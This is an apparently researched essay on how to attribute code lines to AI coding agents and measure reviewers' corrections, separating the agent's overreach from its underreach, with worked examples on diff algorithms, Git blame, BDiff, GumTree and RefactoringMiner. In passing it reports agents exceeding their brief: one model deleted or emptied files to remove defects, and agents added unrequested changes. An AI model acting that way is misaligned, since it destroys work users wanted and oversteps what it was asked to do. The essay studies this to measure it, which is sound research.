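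Git AI built the kind of repair software that Entire decided against. It rewrites Git AI's notes after a rebase, squash, amend or cherry-pick, usually within a tenth of a second, but has some known gaps, such as files moved with `git mv`. Git AI's *Changelog* suggests that Entire was right about the difficulty. Several teams found that squash merges, pull requests from forks or rebased branches had dropped or misattributed their notes. The developers later rewrote the whole system and added a program that tests it with random sequences of history changes.

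A study of reviewers' edits needs attribution to last only from the agent's first edit until someone compares the agent version with the merged version. A researcher who collects the original commits should also save the notes attached to them, because after a squash even a perfectly repaired note covers only the lines in the new commit.

### Where the attribution goes wrong

Attribution methods often treat whatever they can't trace to the agent as human work. When the record has gaps, such as unsigned commits, these methods count human edits that never happened, which can be mistaken for signs of overreach or underreach.

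A replay of an agent's changes can miss those made with shell commands. An agent can change a file with an editing tool, whose call contains the new text, or with a command such as `sed`, whose effect depends on what is already in the file. Suppose an agent adds `log(url)` with an editing tool and later removes it with `sed`. A replay that covered only edits and writes would still contain the line, so its absence from the commit would count as a human deletion. Similarly, a line the agent added with `sed` would count as a human addition. In *SWE-chat*, more than 45% of tool calls were shell commands, while edits and writes together made up about 16%. Many shell commands only read files or run programs, so the share that changed code must be smaller, but leaving them all out of a replay is risky.

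Cursor's specification recommends attributing the output of an agent's scripts to the agent, and suggests comparing the files before and after a script runs. Git AI added support for shell commands during 2026. If an agent runs a command that generates a database migration (a script that changes the database's structure), the tool now credits the file to the agent and to that command. Crediting the agent is reasonable because it chose to run the command, but one short command can produce thousands of lines. Git AI's statistics leave out lockfiles and other generated files by default. A study of deletions that follows the same default will miss reviewers' deletions of unwanted generated files.

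When a person and an agent edit the same file at once, the transcript may no longer match the file. Baumann and colleagues name this as a weakness of their replay. For example, the developer might add the check for empty addresses while the agent is still working, and the agent might then read the file and rewrite it in full. Because the check first appears in the agent's tool call, the replay gives it the agent tag, and the underreach isn't counted.

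How often this happens depends partly on how long the tool waits between snapshots. Git AI takes one around each tool call, so a person has little time to interfere unless a command runs for a long time. According to Danjou, Entire captures human edits between the agent's turns, so it could confuse human and agent edits made at any point during a turn. In *SWE-chat*, the median Claude Code turn lasts about 20 seconds, but one in a thousand lasts 55 minutes or more.

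Formatters change the text of a line without changing what it does. If the developer's editor reformats the file on saving, a replay may count every affected agent line as a human overwrite. Semantica, another attribution tool, counts such lines separately. In its example, the agent receives credit for 18 of 43 lines, of which 15 match exactly, 2 were modified and 1 was only reformatted. Agent Trace lets a tool name the formatter in its metadata, which warns the reader but doesn't identify the lines it changed. If the project's formatter is known, the researcher can run it on all three versions before comparing them to remove most differences in layout. Line endings also need to be made consistent, because Windows and Unix mark them differently. Git AI had to correct for this after mixed line endings inflated some of its diffs.

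A replay can mislabel code that the developer wrote before the session but hadn't committed. Suppose the check for empty addresses is such code. The parent commit doesn't contain it, so a replay doesn't tag it as base. If the agent edits only the line with the timeout, the check is tagged as a human addition and looks like something the agent forgot. If the agent rewrites the whole file, the check is tagged as the agent's. Recording tools handle this better, because whogitit saves the file as it was before the agent's first edit, and Git AI's first hook marks any earlier changes as human. A researcher with only a transcript can use the text from the agent's first read of the file as the base version.

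Recording tools can also stop working without anyone noticing. According to Git AI's changelog, Copilot's command-line tool changed the names of its tool calls, the Codex desktop app began sending names in a different form, and Cursor introduced a new editing tool. Each change left the agent's edits untracked until Git AI was updated. An untracked agent line may be labeled unknown, or human if the next checkpoint treats it as an earlier change. A sudden rise in human additions after an agent update is therefore a reason to inspect some transcripts before concluding that the agent has started leaving work undone.

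## Turning line origins into signs of overreach or underreach

A plus or minus sign in the reviewer's diff doesn't show whether the agent did too much or too little. When the reviewer restores a line the agent shouldn't have removed, the diff shows an addition, although the agent overreached. A deletion can also correct underreach. For example, an agent asked to make `fetch` retry failed downloads might add the retries but leave the old comment `# TODO: retry`, so the reviewer has to delete the comment to finish the job.

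In general, a human edit suggests overreach if it reverses one of the agent's changes, and underreach if it makes a change the agent didn't make.

### The four cases

| Human edit | Sign in the diff | Suggests | Number of lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes code the agent added | − | Overreach | D |
| Restores code the agent removed | + | Overreach | R |
| Adds new code | + | Underreach | N |
| Deletes old code the agent left in place | − | Underreach | L |

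Treating every reviewer deletion as overreach and every addition as underreach is correct when the reviewer deletes the agent's code or writes new code, but wrong when the reviewer restores code the agent removed or deletes code that was there before the agent's change.

Restorations can be large. In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Wynter (2026) planted defects in 25 pull requests, had Claude models review and repair them, and told the models to keep changes minimal. In 44 of 125 unaided runs, the largest model, Claude Fable 5.1, removed the defect by deleting or emptying a file that the pull request had added, or by undoing a rename. Wynter's company sells the checker that the experiment compared with unaided agents, though the program that scored the runs did not use it. Anyone who wanted the deleted feature would have to restore the file, and the many added lines in the diff would look like severe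 underreach.

A deletion in tyro, a Python library for building command-line programs, points to underreach. Watanabe and colleagues, in their study of Claude Code pull requests, describe tyro's pull request 266, which added examples to the documentation, corrected its formatting and refined its descriptions of settings. A later commit in the same pull request deleted an outdated section on optional dependencies from the installation instructions. The researchers judged that this section should have been removed with the related code changes. tyro's *Installation* page describes only a standard and a development installation. The deleted section was old text that the agent had left in place, but in a raw count of deletions it would appear as unwanted agent work.

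Agents seem to leave old code behind fairly often. *To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human* (Ebrahimi, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) compared five models' patches with the developers' own patches on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. On the 197 tasks that all five models solved, each model kept an average of 28% to 35% of the lines that the developer had deleted. Keeping a line isn't always a mistake, since another fix may work without deleting it, but ordinary tests rarely check whether old code was removed. The researchers added checks for removal to 34 tasks in which deletion was a large part of the fix, and ran four newer models on them. Of the 86 patches that passed the original tests, 29 still contained code that the developer's fix had removed.

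Even neighbouring deletions can suggest opposite errors. *RepoClean* (Yuan, Zhou et al., 2026) put obsolete code back into Python projects and told agents to clean it up. In Jedi, a code-completion library, a DeepSeek model kept an obsolete method for saving an object's state and added a new method for restoring that state. A reviewer would have to delete both. Deleting the old method would suggest underreach and deleting the new one would suggest overreach, although the diff would mark both with minus signs. In explainshell, a tool that explains shell commands, Kimi K3 deleted a method that the program still needed, so a reviewer would have to restore it.

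When a reviewer deletes old code, this suggests underreach only if the request called for removing that code, at least implicitly. On 40 of their tasks, Yuan and colleagues replaced the cleanup instruction with a general request to repair the project. The three models they tested then deleted 28 to 37 percentage points less of the obsolete code, while their success at repairing the broken functions changed much less. An agent that repairs the program and leaves the obsolete code has arguably fulfilled the general request, so a reviewer's deletion of that code is weaker evidence of underreach than it would be after an explicit cleanup request.

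### Counting the lines

Let A be the number of lines the agent added, and B the number of base lines it removed. With the symbols from the table, the formulas are:

- Overreach count = D + R
- Underreach count = N + L
- Overreach share = (D + R) ÷ (A + B)
- Underreach share = (N + L) ÷ a denominator that the researcher must choose and state

The raw diff from the agent version to the merged version gives D + L deletions and R + N additions, so each total mixes overreach and underreach.

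Suppose an agent adds 40 lines and removes 20. The reviewer deletes 4 of the lines the agent added, restores 15 of the lines it removed, adds 3 new lines, and deletes 12 old lines that the agent had kept.

| Human edit | Lines | Direction by sign | Direction by origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes agent lines | 4 | Overreach | Overreach |
| Restores removed lines | 15 | Underreach | Overreach |
| Adds new lines | 3 | Underreach | Underreach |
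| Deletes old lines | 12 | Overreach | Underreach |
| **Total overreach** | | **16** | **19** |
| **Total underreach** | | **18** | **15** |

The raw diff shows 16 deletions and 18 additions, which suggests more underreach than overreach. Classifying the lines by origin gives 19 lines of overreach and 15 of underreach. The raw reading misclassifies 27 of the 34 lines, but most of these errors cancel out, so each total is off by only three lines. A researcher who had only the totals would have no reason to suspect a problem.

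Line origin also shows how to classify some edits that appear as one deletion and one addition. If the agent rewrote a line and the reviewer changes it back, the reviewer has deleted an agent line and restored an old one, and both changes count as overreach. If the reviewer updates an old line that the agent should have changed, the deletion and the addition both count as underreach. Watanabe and colleagues describe one such case, in which a later commit raised a version number from 3.0.0-alpha01 to 3.0.0-alpha02 because the agent had not done so. If the reviewer replaces the agent's line with a new one, line origin doesn't show whether the edit corrects overreach or underreach, so it still adds one to each count.

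Studies that compare totals without tracing lines can't make these distinctions. In *Who Writes the Docs in SE 3.0?*, Yamasaki, Joshua and colleagues (2026) compared the number of lines an agent added with the number a human later deleted in 119 files from documentation pull requests. They took a large number of deletions as a sign that the human had mostly removed the agent's work. In 17 files, the human deleted more lines than the agent had added, so some of the deleted lines must have come from elsewhere. The deletions in the other 102 files may include older lines too. Where the agent's additions outnumbered the human's deletions, the paper reports that an average of 86.8% of the agent's lines survived, but the true figure could be higher.

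### Choosing a denominator

The number of lines the agent changed, A + B, is a suitable denominator for the overreach count because it includes every line in that count. Each counted line is either one the agent added and a human deleted, or one the agent removed and a human restored. The share therefore runs from 0%, when humans reversed nothing, to 100%, when they reversed every change. In the example it is 19 ÷ 60, or about 32%.

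Dividing by added lines alone would fail for an agent that only removed code. When Watanabe and colleagues measured revisions relative to the first submission, they divided by the sum of added and deleted lines because some submissions had none of one or the other. GitHub's *Lines of Code metrics* also count both the lines Copilot adds and the lines it deletes.

Reporting the two parts of the overreach share separately also helps. In the example, the reviewer deleted 4 of the 40 lines the agent added (10%) but restored 15 of the 20 it removed (75%). This agent's main problem is removing code that the reviewer wanted to keep, which the combined 32% doesn't show.

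The number of lines in the finished code would be a less suitable denominator for an overreach share. Baumann and colleagues use it to measure how much of a commit the agent wrote, dividing the agent's surviving lines by all committed lines. It works for that purpose, but it includes lines the reviewer added, so an overreach share would fall whenever the reviewer wrote more code, even if the agent had overreached just as much.

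Underreach has no natural denominator because the ideal one, the amount of work the request called for, is unknown. Old code that should be deleted has a definite length, but the length of missing code depends on who writes it. One reviewer might write the check for empty addresses in two lines and another in ten.

Researchers could divide by the agent's changed lines again, which gives 15 ÷ 60, or 25%, in the example. But the missing lines aren't part of the agent's changes, so the ratio can exceed 100%. If an agent adds 2 lines and the reviewer has to add the other 48, it is 2,400%. Large ratios are common in practice. Among the revised pull requests in Watanabe and colleagues' study, the lines changed after the first submission, counting both additions and deletions, were a median of 94.3% of the lines in that submission for agents and 121.1% for humans.

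Another option is the number of lines in the final change, from the base version to the merged version. In the example, 36 of the agent's additions and 5 of its removals survived, and the reviewer contributed 3 additions and 12 removals, so the final change has 56 lines. The underreach share is then 15 ÷ 56, or 27%. This share can't exceed 100%, but it also depends on overreach. If the reviewer had deleted another 20 agent lines, the final change would have had 36 lines and the share would have been 42%, although the agent had left no more work undone.

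For deletions, benchmarks avoid this problem by using a reference solution. Ebrahimi and colleagues calculate deletion recall, the share of the lines deleted by the developer that the model also deleted. In an ordinary pull request, the merged version could serve as the reference. The example's merged version lacks 17 old lines, of which the agent removed 5, so the agent's recall is 29%. If the reviewer had overlooked the 12 leftover lines, the agent's recall would have been 5 out of 5, or 100%. A careless reviewer can therefore make an agent look thorough. It is safer to report underreach as a plain count and to give any ratio with its denominator.

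### Whole hunks and scattered lines

The overreach count weights every line equally, but some reversals are better evidence than others. The strongest is a whole-hunk reversion, in which the reviewer returns a hunk to its base version by deleting every line the agent added and restoring every line it removed. A hunk here should be a block that someone could revert on its own, which is how Goel and colleagues divide patches.

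When a reviewer reverts a whole hunk, they keep nothing the agent did there, though the reason may be unrelated to scope, such as a bug. A reviewer who deletes only a few scattered lines has accepted the change in some form and may just be tidying it, for example by dropping a redundant variable. Scattered lines are also easier to attribute wrongly, because a single short line is much more likely than a ten-line block to have a duplicate elsewhere in the file.

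It is also useful to track whole functions. *What to Cut?* (Watanabe, Shirai and colleagues, 2026), a separate study from the one on Claude Code, tracked functions that agents had added in Python pull requests, using a detection tool to avoid counting renamed or moved functions as deleted. In pull requests with revisions, 323 of 3,257 functions (9.9%) were gone by the merge, including 3.9% that were lost because someone deleted the whole file. These deletions don't always mean overreach. *What to Cut?* mentions changed requirements, design decisions and merging a function into existing code as other possible reasons. The study covers only code that agents added, so finding restorations would require a matching search for functions that an agent removed and a human put back.

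Counting only whole-hunk reversions would miss some clear overreach. In `fetch`, the agent put the timeout and `log(url)` in the same hunk. Nobody had asked for logging, but because the reviewer kept the timeout, deleting `log(url)` wasn't a whole-hunk reversion. A study should therefore count all the overreach lines and report how many came from whole hunks. In the 40-line example, 15 restored lines that make up one function would be better evidence than 15 single lines from different files.

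### Why the two counts should stay separate

Subtracting underreach from overreach to get a single score would be misleading, because unwanted changes don't make up for missing ones. In the example, the score would be 19 − 15, or 4 lines of net overreach. An agent that added four unwanted lines and left nothing undone would get the same score, although its reviewer would have had far less to correct.

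A single mistake can produce signs of both overreach and underreach that cancel out in the net score. Ebrahimi and colleagues found that in 29.0% of the patches that passed the tests, the model kept code that the developer had removed and added a condition or bypass around it, a pattern they call Guard-and-Go. A reviewer who preferred the developer's solution would delete both the old code and the model's bypass. The first deletion would suggest underreach and the second overreach. If the old code and the bypass were each five lines long, the net score would be zero.

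A net score can also make progress look better than it is. Ebrahimi and colleagues built a benchmark of 200 tasks that required only deletions. In 114 tasks, GPT-4.1 left in place some of the code it should have deleted. In another 14, it removed all of that code but made an invalid edit, usually by deleting too much. For the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 20 and 32, so it failed 52 tasks and made more than twice as many of these invalid edits as GPT-4.1. But subtracting the invalid edits from the incomplete deletions gives a net score of 100 for GPT-4.1 and −12 for GPT-5.6 Sol, which makes the newer model look nearly balanced.

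Using a net score to guide training would cause the same problem. In a pilot, Ebrahimi and colleagues added examples of deletion to the training data of a 7-billion-parameter model. The share of tasks in which the model left behind code it should have deleted fell from 80.4% to 66.5%, but the share in which it removed the code and made an invalid edit rose from 13.1% to 19.8%. The difference between the two shares shrank by 20.6 percentage points, while the share of tasks the model got right rose by only 7.2 points. The rise in invalid edits offset almost half of the reduction in incomplete deletions, but a net score would have counted that rise as an improvement.

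## Handling moved and rewritten code

Suppose an agent adds a 30-line function, `clean_text`, to one file, and the reviewer moves it unchanged to another. The project has accepted everything the agent wrote, but the diff from the agent version to the merged version shows 30 deletions in the first file and 30 additions in the second. Classifying lines by origin doesn't help, because the deletions look like agent code that a human removed (D = 30) and the additions look like new human code (N = 30). The move therefore counts as 30 lines of overreach and 30 lines of underreach.

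Suppose the reviewer also changes three of the lines during the move. The diff still shows 30 deletions and 30 additions, as it would if the reviewer had replaced the function with a new one. An accurate method would report 27 moved lines and 3 rewritten ones.

Tools that try to detect moves differ in what they match. Git has options that match whole files or lines. *BDiff* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that matches blocks of text. GumTree compares code structure in two versions of one file. RefactoringMiner, which Alikhanifard and Tsantalis (2024) extended to produce diffs, compares code structure across all the files in a change. The table shows what each would report for `clean_text`.

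| Method | Move without changes | Move with three changed lines |
|---|---|---|
| `git diff` | 30 deletions, 30 additions | 30 deletions, 30 additions |
| `git diff --color-moved` | Same counts, but all 60 lines have the colour for moved code | Same counts, but up to 54 lines have that colour |
| `git blame -C` | 30 lines from the agent | Up to 27 lines from the agent, the rest from the reviewer |
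| BDiff | 30 deletions, 30 additions | 30 deletions, 30 additions |
| GumTree | A deleted function and an inserted one | A deleted function and an inserted one |
| RefactoringMiner | One moved function | One moved function with changes inside it |

### How a diff chooses matching lines

A diff matches lines in order, so when code moves within a file, the diff shows some code as both deleted and added, which may not be the code that moved. Suppose the reviewer moves `clean_text`, the agent's 30-line function, past an old 10-line function in the same file. The shortest diff keeps `clean_text` in place and shows the old function as 10 deletions and 10 additions. Classifying by line origin counts the 10 deleted old lines and 10 new lines as 20 lines of underreach, although the reviewer only moved the agent's function.

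The result also depends on the diff algorithm. Git uses the Myers algorithm by default, which looks for the shortest list of edits and can match blank lines and lone brackets. The alternative Histogram algorithm first matches the lines that occur least often, splits the file at those lines, and repeats the process above and below them.

*How Different Are Different diff Algorithms in Git?* (Nugroho, Hata and Matsumoto, 2019) compares the Myers and Histogram algorithms. In one example, a developer reorganised a Java method that loads an icon but left the line that looks up the icon's address unchanged. Myers matched some of the brackets around that line and reported the line as both deleted and added. Histogram matched the line because it occurred only once in each version.

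Across 14 Java projects, the choice of diff algorithm changed the counts of added and deleted lines in between 1.7% and 8.2% of commits. The researchers also judged a sample of 377 changes by hand and, for code, preferred Histogram's output in 62.6% of files and Myers's in 16.9%. When Lu and colleagues tried each of Git's four algorithms as the first step of BDiff, the length of the result differed in 144 of 2,976 cases, and Histogram's was most often the shortest. Histogram is therefore the better default for counting reviewers' edits, but it can't fix the `clean_text` example because Git still compares each file separately.

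### Git's own move and copy detection

Git's `-M` option pairs a deleted file with a new one if their similarity meets a threshold, 50% by default. The `-C` option also looks for new files that copy an existing one. Both options match whole files, so they would help if the reviewer had renamed the file that contains `clean_text`, but not when one function moves between two existing files, whatever the threshold.

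The `--color-moved` option gives a separate colour to lines that the diff deletes in one place and adds in another, including in a different file. By default, it ignores blocks with fewer than 20 letters and digits. A lone `return None` has only ten, so Git won't colour it as moved even if the same statement was deleted elsewhere. The lines must also be identical, apart from spacing if the user allows it. The three lines that the reviewer changed would therefore keep their ordinary colours, and so would any very short run of lines between them. The option only changes the display, so a program that counts plus and minus signs would still find 30 of each.

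`git blame` is more useful for tracing reviewers' edits. With `-M` it follows lines that moved within a file, and with `-C` it also checks other files that the same commit changed. By default, it only matches moved text that has at least 20 letters and digits within a file, or 40 across files. Running `git blame -C` on the merged version traces the unchanged lines of `clean_text` to the agent's commit, so a researcher can remove them from both counts.

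Git AI, the tool that records authorship as people and agents write code, stopped using copy detection in the blame behind its diffs in April 2026. According to Git AI's *Attribution coverage and better prompt telemetry*, copy detection was producing false "no-data" regions in some commits. The entry doesn't explain how, but a likely cause is that copy detection traces a line to where it came from. If an agent copies ten lines from an old file into a new function, blame credits them to an old commit for which Git AI may have no record.

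Even if the record existed, attributing the copied lines to the old commit would be wrong for the directional reading. The agent chose to put a copy in the new function, so a reviewer who deletes it is reversing the agent's change. Copy detection is therefore useful for tracing where the reviewer's additions came from, but it shouldn't be used to decide which lines the agent added.

If an agent moves an existing 30-line function without being asked and the reviewer moves it back, the reviewer deletes the 30 lines the agent added and restores the 30 it removed. Both changes correctly count as overreach, but they total 60 lines for one unwanted move. Recording one reversed move of 30 lines would be more accurate.

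### Matching blocks of text

BDiff takes Git's list of deleted and added lines and looks for a simpler explanation:

1. Within each hunk, it finds single lines that somebody split into several, and several lines that somebody joined into one.
2. It compares the remaining deleted and added lines in each hunk to find updated lines.
3. It compares runs of deleted lines with runs of added lines throughout the file to find moved blocks. Two lines match if they are identical or if their text similarity is above 0.6.
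4. It compares the added lines with every line of the old file to find copied blocks.
5. If one line could belong to several matches, it chooses the combination with the lowest total weight.

The weight of a moved or copied block is

weight = edits ÷ length + (1 − context similarity) ÷ 10 + distance ÷ 100.

The number of edits starts at 2 for a move and 3 for a copy, and it rises if the block's indentation or any of its lines changed. The context is the four lines above and below the block. For an unchanged move, the first term is about 0.07 (2 ÷ 30) if the block has 30 lines and 1 if it has two. The formula therefore strongly favours one long move over many short ones, and it uses context and distance mainly to break ties.

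If the reviewer had moved `clean_text` within its file, BDiff should report one moved block, or one moved block with three updated lines if the changes were small. But it compares two versions of a single file, so it can't connect a deletion in one file with an addition in another. A researcher could join the files into one text before running it, although Lu and colleagues didn't test BDiff that way.

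In a test of BDiff's accuracy, a program made random edits to 3,000 files. BDiff found 95.3% of all the edits but only about 83% of the moved and copied blocks. Some of the errors came from Git's initial list of changed lines, and others from similar passages in the same file. The test doesn't penalise BDiff for reporting moves that never happened. Such mistakes are serious for the directional reading because a false move can hide code that the reviewer deleted.

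Short blocks are the most likely to be matched falsely. By default, BDiff requires a moved block to have at least two lines, not counting blank lines or lines with only a bracket or something similarly common. It ignores single-line moves because they are prone to false positives. If the reviewer moved `log(url)` two lines down, BDiff would still report a deletion and an addition. This error is probably better than a false match, since it adds only one line to each count.

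### Comparing the structure of the code

Tree-based tools turn each version of a program into an abstract syntax tree, which represents the code as nested parts. A function contains statements, and a statement contains names and values. The tools then list the operations that turn the old tree into the new one. Each operation inserts, deletes or updates a part, or moves it together with everything inside it.

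*A Structural Model for Contextual Code Changes* (Brody, Alon and Yahav, 2020) gives a C# example in which a developer shortens `Where(<predicate>).First()` to `First(<predicate>)`. It describes the edit with three operations on the syntax tree, whatever the predicate contains. With a move operation, the predicate can stay intact, so a tool doesn't have to delete and reinsert it piece by piece.

GumTree matches trees in two stages. It first searches from the top down for large identical parts, then works upwards from those matches to pair the larger parts that contain them. Like most such tools, it aims for a short list of operations, but the shortest list isn't always the right one. *Hyperparameter Optimization for AST Differencing* (2020) cites earlier research that found four kinds of imprecision in GumTree's output: redundant, spurious, arbitrary and ghost changes.

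Alikhanifard and Tsantalis give an example of a misleading diff from Buck, a build tool. A developer moved almost the entire body of a method called `getAllPaths` into a new method, `getAllPathsWork`. The diff tool GumTree reported this as a rename of `getAllPaths`, because that made the list of operations shorter, so what remained of the original method looked new. If a reviewer split an agent's function this way, the agent's own function could be counted as something the reviewer had to add.

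GumTree can also match unrelated code when the real match is in another file. In the database project Crate, developers moved two methods out of a file and two unrelated methods into it. GumTree matched the removed methods to the added ones, as if they had been renamed. The same could happen to `clean_text` if the reviewer put other code in its place.

RefactoringMiner avoids this by considering every changed file together. It works in four steps:

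1. Match the classes, methods and fields that have the same signature in both versions. A method's signature is its name and the types of its parameters.
2. Within the matched classes, compare the remaining methods statement by statement to find any with a new name or new parameters.
3. Match the remaining classes by the methods and fields they have in common.
4. Compare the methods that are still unmatched across all the classes, which reveals moves between files.

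In a Java project, `clean_text` would remain unmatched until the fourth step, when the tool would find its statements in the other file. RefactoringMiner tries replacing the parts of two statements that differ, such as variable names, and matches the statements if they then become identical. It doesn't require a minimum text similarity. It treats two methods as the same only if they have more matched statements than unmatched ones. With 27 of 30 lines unchanged, `clean_text` would easily meet that condition.

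Alikhanifard and Tsantalis tested the tools on 800 bug fixes and 188 commits that reorganised code. In the table, precision is the share of a tool's matches that were right, and recall is the share of true matches that the tool found.

| Change | RefactoringMiner 3.0: precision, recall | GumTree 3.0 "simple": precision, recall |
|---|---|---|
| Extract part of a method into a new one | 99.6%, 99.6% | 90.7%, 73.5% |
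| Rename a method | 100%, 99.1% | 98.2%, 97.3% |
| Rename a variable | 100%, 98.6% | 53.1%, 40.7% |
| Merge duplicates or create them | 99.7%, 98.4% | 59.3%, 10.3% |

The figures for duplicates matter when an agent pastes the same ten lines into two functions and the reviewer replaces both copies with one shared function. GumTree can match each piece of old code with only one piece of new code, and vice versa. At best, it would match one copy with the shared function and treat the other as ten deleted lines, which would look like overreach.

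RefactoringMiner's results may look better on this benchmark than they would elsewhere. Alikhanifard and Tsantalis developed both the tool and the benchmark, and only one of them checked the matches unless a case was debatable. The commits are all in Java, and those from the reorganising group changed only one or two files each. The figures in the table don't measure moves between files, except where the duplicates involved them. The researchers tested those moves separately and found RefactoringMiner more accurate than an extension of GumTree that joins the trees of all the files.

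Repeated statements are a problem for structural tools too. In 752 of the 988 commits (76%), at least one statement, such as `break` or `return`, occurred more than once. RefactoringMiner chooses between the copies partly by checking whether the neighbouring statements match and how deeply each copy is nested.

### Why rewrites need their own category

In a rewrite, the reviewer replaces agent code with different code that serves the same purpose. To find rewrites, a researcher can pair each deleted block with an added block in the same position and check how similar they are. One simple way to measure similarity is to count the single-character edits needed to turn one line into the other, divide by the length of the longer line, and subtract the result from 1.

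Suppose the agent had put `log(url)` at the top of `fetch`, and consider three ways a reviewer might edit the function.

| Agent's line | Reviewer's line | Similarity | Same role? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `reply = get(url, timeout=10)` | `reply = get(url, timeout=30)` | 96% | Yes |
| `log(url)` | `if not url:` | 36% | No |
| `log(url)` | `logger.info("fetching %s", url)` | 26% | Yes |

With a threshold of 0%, every deletion next to an addition counts as a rewrite. This would hide the unwanted logging, a real sign of overreach, and the missing check for empty addresses, a real sign of underreach. With a threshold of 100%, no changed line counts as a rewrite, so replacing 10 with 30 is treated as both overreach and underreach.

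No threshold in between classifies all three edits correctly either. The new logging line has the same role as the old one but is less similar to it than the unrelated check is. A 50% threshold gets two of the three right, and a 30% threshold gets only one.

Considering the surrounding lines doesn't necessarily help. For updated lines, BDiff weights text similarity at 0.6 and context at 0.4, and requires a combined score of at least 0.5. If the context is identical, a text similarity of about 17% is enough, so BDiff could pair all three edits in the table. Researchers should therefore report their counts at several thresholds and check a sample of the pairs by hand.

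Rewrites need a separate category because replacing code doesn't show whether the agent did too much or too little. For example, a reviewer who changes the timeout in `fetch` from ten seconds to thirty agrees that `fetch` should have a timeout but wants a different value.

This category should include only the agent's own lines, because line origin already gives a direction to updates of old ones. The order of the checks also matters:

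1. Match the reviewer's additions with the base lines that the agent removed, and count any matches as restorations.
2. Match moved code, and treat it as agent code that survived.
3. Pair the remaining deletions and additions in the same position, and count those with the same role as rewrites.
4. Count what is left as overreach or underreach according to its origin.

If the researcher looked for rewrites first, an agent's line that a reviewer changed back to its old form would look like a rewrite, which would hide a clear case of overreach. For `clean_text` with three changed lines, these steps give 27 moved lines, 3 rewritten lines and zero for both directional counts.

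Pairing whole blocks works better than pairing single lines. If a reviewer replaces 12 lines of the agent's code with 4 that do the same job, pairing line by line would record four rewrites and eight lines of overreach, although the agent's code was only longer than necessary. Recording one rewrite, from 12 lines to 4, keeps the difference in length without counting it as overreach or underreach.

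Some rewrites only add or delete code within a line. If the agent wrote `get(url, timeout=10, retries=5)` and the reviewer deleted only `retries=5`, the edit suggests overreach just as deleting a separate line would. Comparing the lines token by token, where a token is a single name, number or symbol, would reveal this. Working with tokens can also help identify who wrote what. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) cites earlier work in which blame found the right commit in 94.5% to 99.2% of cases for tokens, compared with 75% to 91% for lines.

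### Which changes count as modifications

A researcher also has to decide whether renaming a variable or reformatting a line counts as an edit. Rahman and colleagues compared two definitions on 644,177 lines that agents and humans had added to 215 projects. They studied changes made after the merge rather than reviewers' edits, but the same choice arises during review.

Under the textual definition, any change to a line counts. Under the structural definition, a change counts only if it alters the shape of the syntax tree for the surrounding function or class. In the paper's example, a function multiplies a price by 0.9 and returns the result. Renaming the variable and replacing 0.9 with 0.8 changes the text but not the shape of the tree. Adding a larger discount for prices above 100 changes both.

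| Author of the code | Lines modified, textual definition | Lines modified, structural definition |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 25.0% | 18.9% |
| Devin | 21.5% | 15.3% |
| Copilot, Codex, Claude Code and Cursor | 20.1% | 15.7% |

Part of each drop is artificial, because the program couldn't classify 18.6% of modifications and left them out of the structural count. Among those it could classify, 14.2% of changes to Devin's lines didn't alter the code's structure, compared with 5.8% of changes to human lines. One commit restyled 128 lines of Devin's code in a PHP software kit to satisfy an automated check. It counts as 128 modifications under the textual definition and 17 under the structural one. In a comparison of agents, such commits would make Devin's work look more heavily corrected than it was.

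The structural definition has its own drawbacks for reading reviewers' edits. It doesn't count changing a timeout from 10 to 30 or a discount from 0.9 to 0.8, though both changes affect what the program does. It also applies to the whole function. If a reviewer renames `reply` and adds the check for empty addresses, the check changes the function's structure, so the renamed lines also count as structural modifications.

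The textual definition is therefore safer for finding edits, and the structural one is useful as a label within the rewrite category. Filtering out spacing changes takes less effort and already helps, since 18.8% of the content changes in the study affected only spacing. Python is an exception because its indentation determines which lines belong to a condition or a loop.

### Following a line by its number or its identity

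When a branch has many commits after the agent version, a researcher may want to trace each agent line through them to find out who changed it and when. The simplest method is to check what is at the line's original number. But if the reviewer adds the two-line check to the top of `fetch`, every later line in the file moves down by two, and this method may report them all as modified. The alternative is to follow each line wherever it moves.

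Rahman and colleagues compared three trackers. The first used line numbers. The second, from their earlier study, used `git blame --reverse` to find the last commit that still contained the line, and assumed that the next commit to touch the file had changed that line. The third, the identity tracker, also used reverse blame, but with `-M` and `-C` to follow moves and copies, and it checked that the next commit had changed the line. One of the researchers then read the history of 299 lines without seeing the trackers' results.

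| Tracker | Reported modifications that were real | Real modifications that it found |
|---|---|---|
| Line number | 35.9% | 84.0% |
| Next commit to touch the file | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| Identity | 98.7% | 92.8% |

Nearly two-thirds of the modifications that the line-number tracker reported never happened. In 46.9% of its reports, only the line's position or the name of its file had changed. The tracker also treated every line in a missing file as deleted, even when the file had only been renamed or moved. It would report all 30 lines of `clean_text` as modified.

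These errors can distort a comparison between human and AI-written code. On the same sample of lines, the identity tracker counted 29.0% of human lines and 34.9% of Devin's lines as modified. The line-number tracker counted 64.5% and 63.8%, so the difference almost disappeared.

The identity tracker's main weakness is repeated lines. It missed 34 of the modified lines in the manual check, and 24 of those had an identical copy elsewhere in the file. It can match a line that a reviewer deleted to a surviving copy, so it slightly undercounts deletions, whereas the line-number tracker greatly overcounts them. To track reviewers' edits, a researcher can run the identity tracker from the agent version to the last commit on the branch.

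### How many deletions are really moves or rewrites

In *SWE-chat*, the collection of agents' sessions, Baumann and colleagues note that their line-by-line comparison misses agent code that a developer rewrites in another file or reorganises into a different form. That comparison would count the move of `clean_text` as 30 human deletions.

In 92 of the 100 deletions checked by hand, nothing resembling the deleted code appeared in the commit. In 4, the code reappeared with few changes, so it had probably been moved or lightly rewritten. In the other 4, the deleted code only resembled committed code. It may have been rewritten more heavily, or the resemblance may be a coincidence.

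Between 4% and 8% of the deletions in the sample were therefore not simple removals, although with only 100 cases the true share could be as high as 15%. Human deletions account for 29.8% of the lines agents produced in *SWE-chat*. If 8% of the deleted lines survived in another form, that figure would fall to 27.4%, and if 4% did, to 28.6%. This assumes that the code that reappeared was about as long as the other deleted code. A few long functions among the moves would make the correction larger.

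So moves and rewrites explain only a small part of the deletions in this dataset. This may not hold for pull requests, because *SWE-chat* covers an earlier stage of the work. Its deletions include experiments and abandoned attempts that a developer would never submit for review. Much of that code should be gone by the time an agent requests a review. If reviewers mostly keep what remains but rename it, simplify it or move it to a better file, moves and rewrites will make up a larger share of the deletions.

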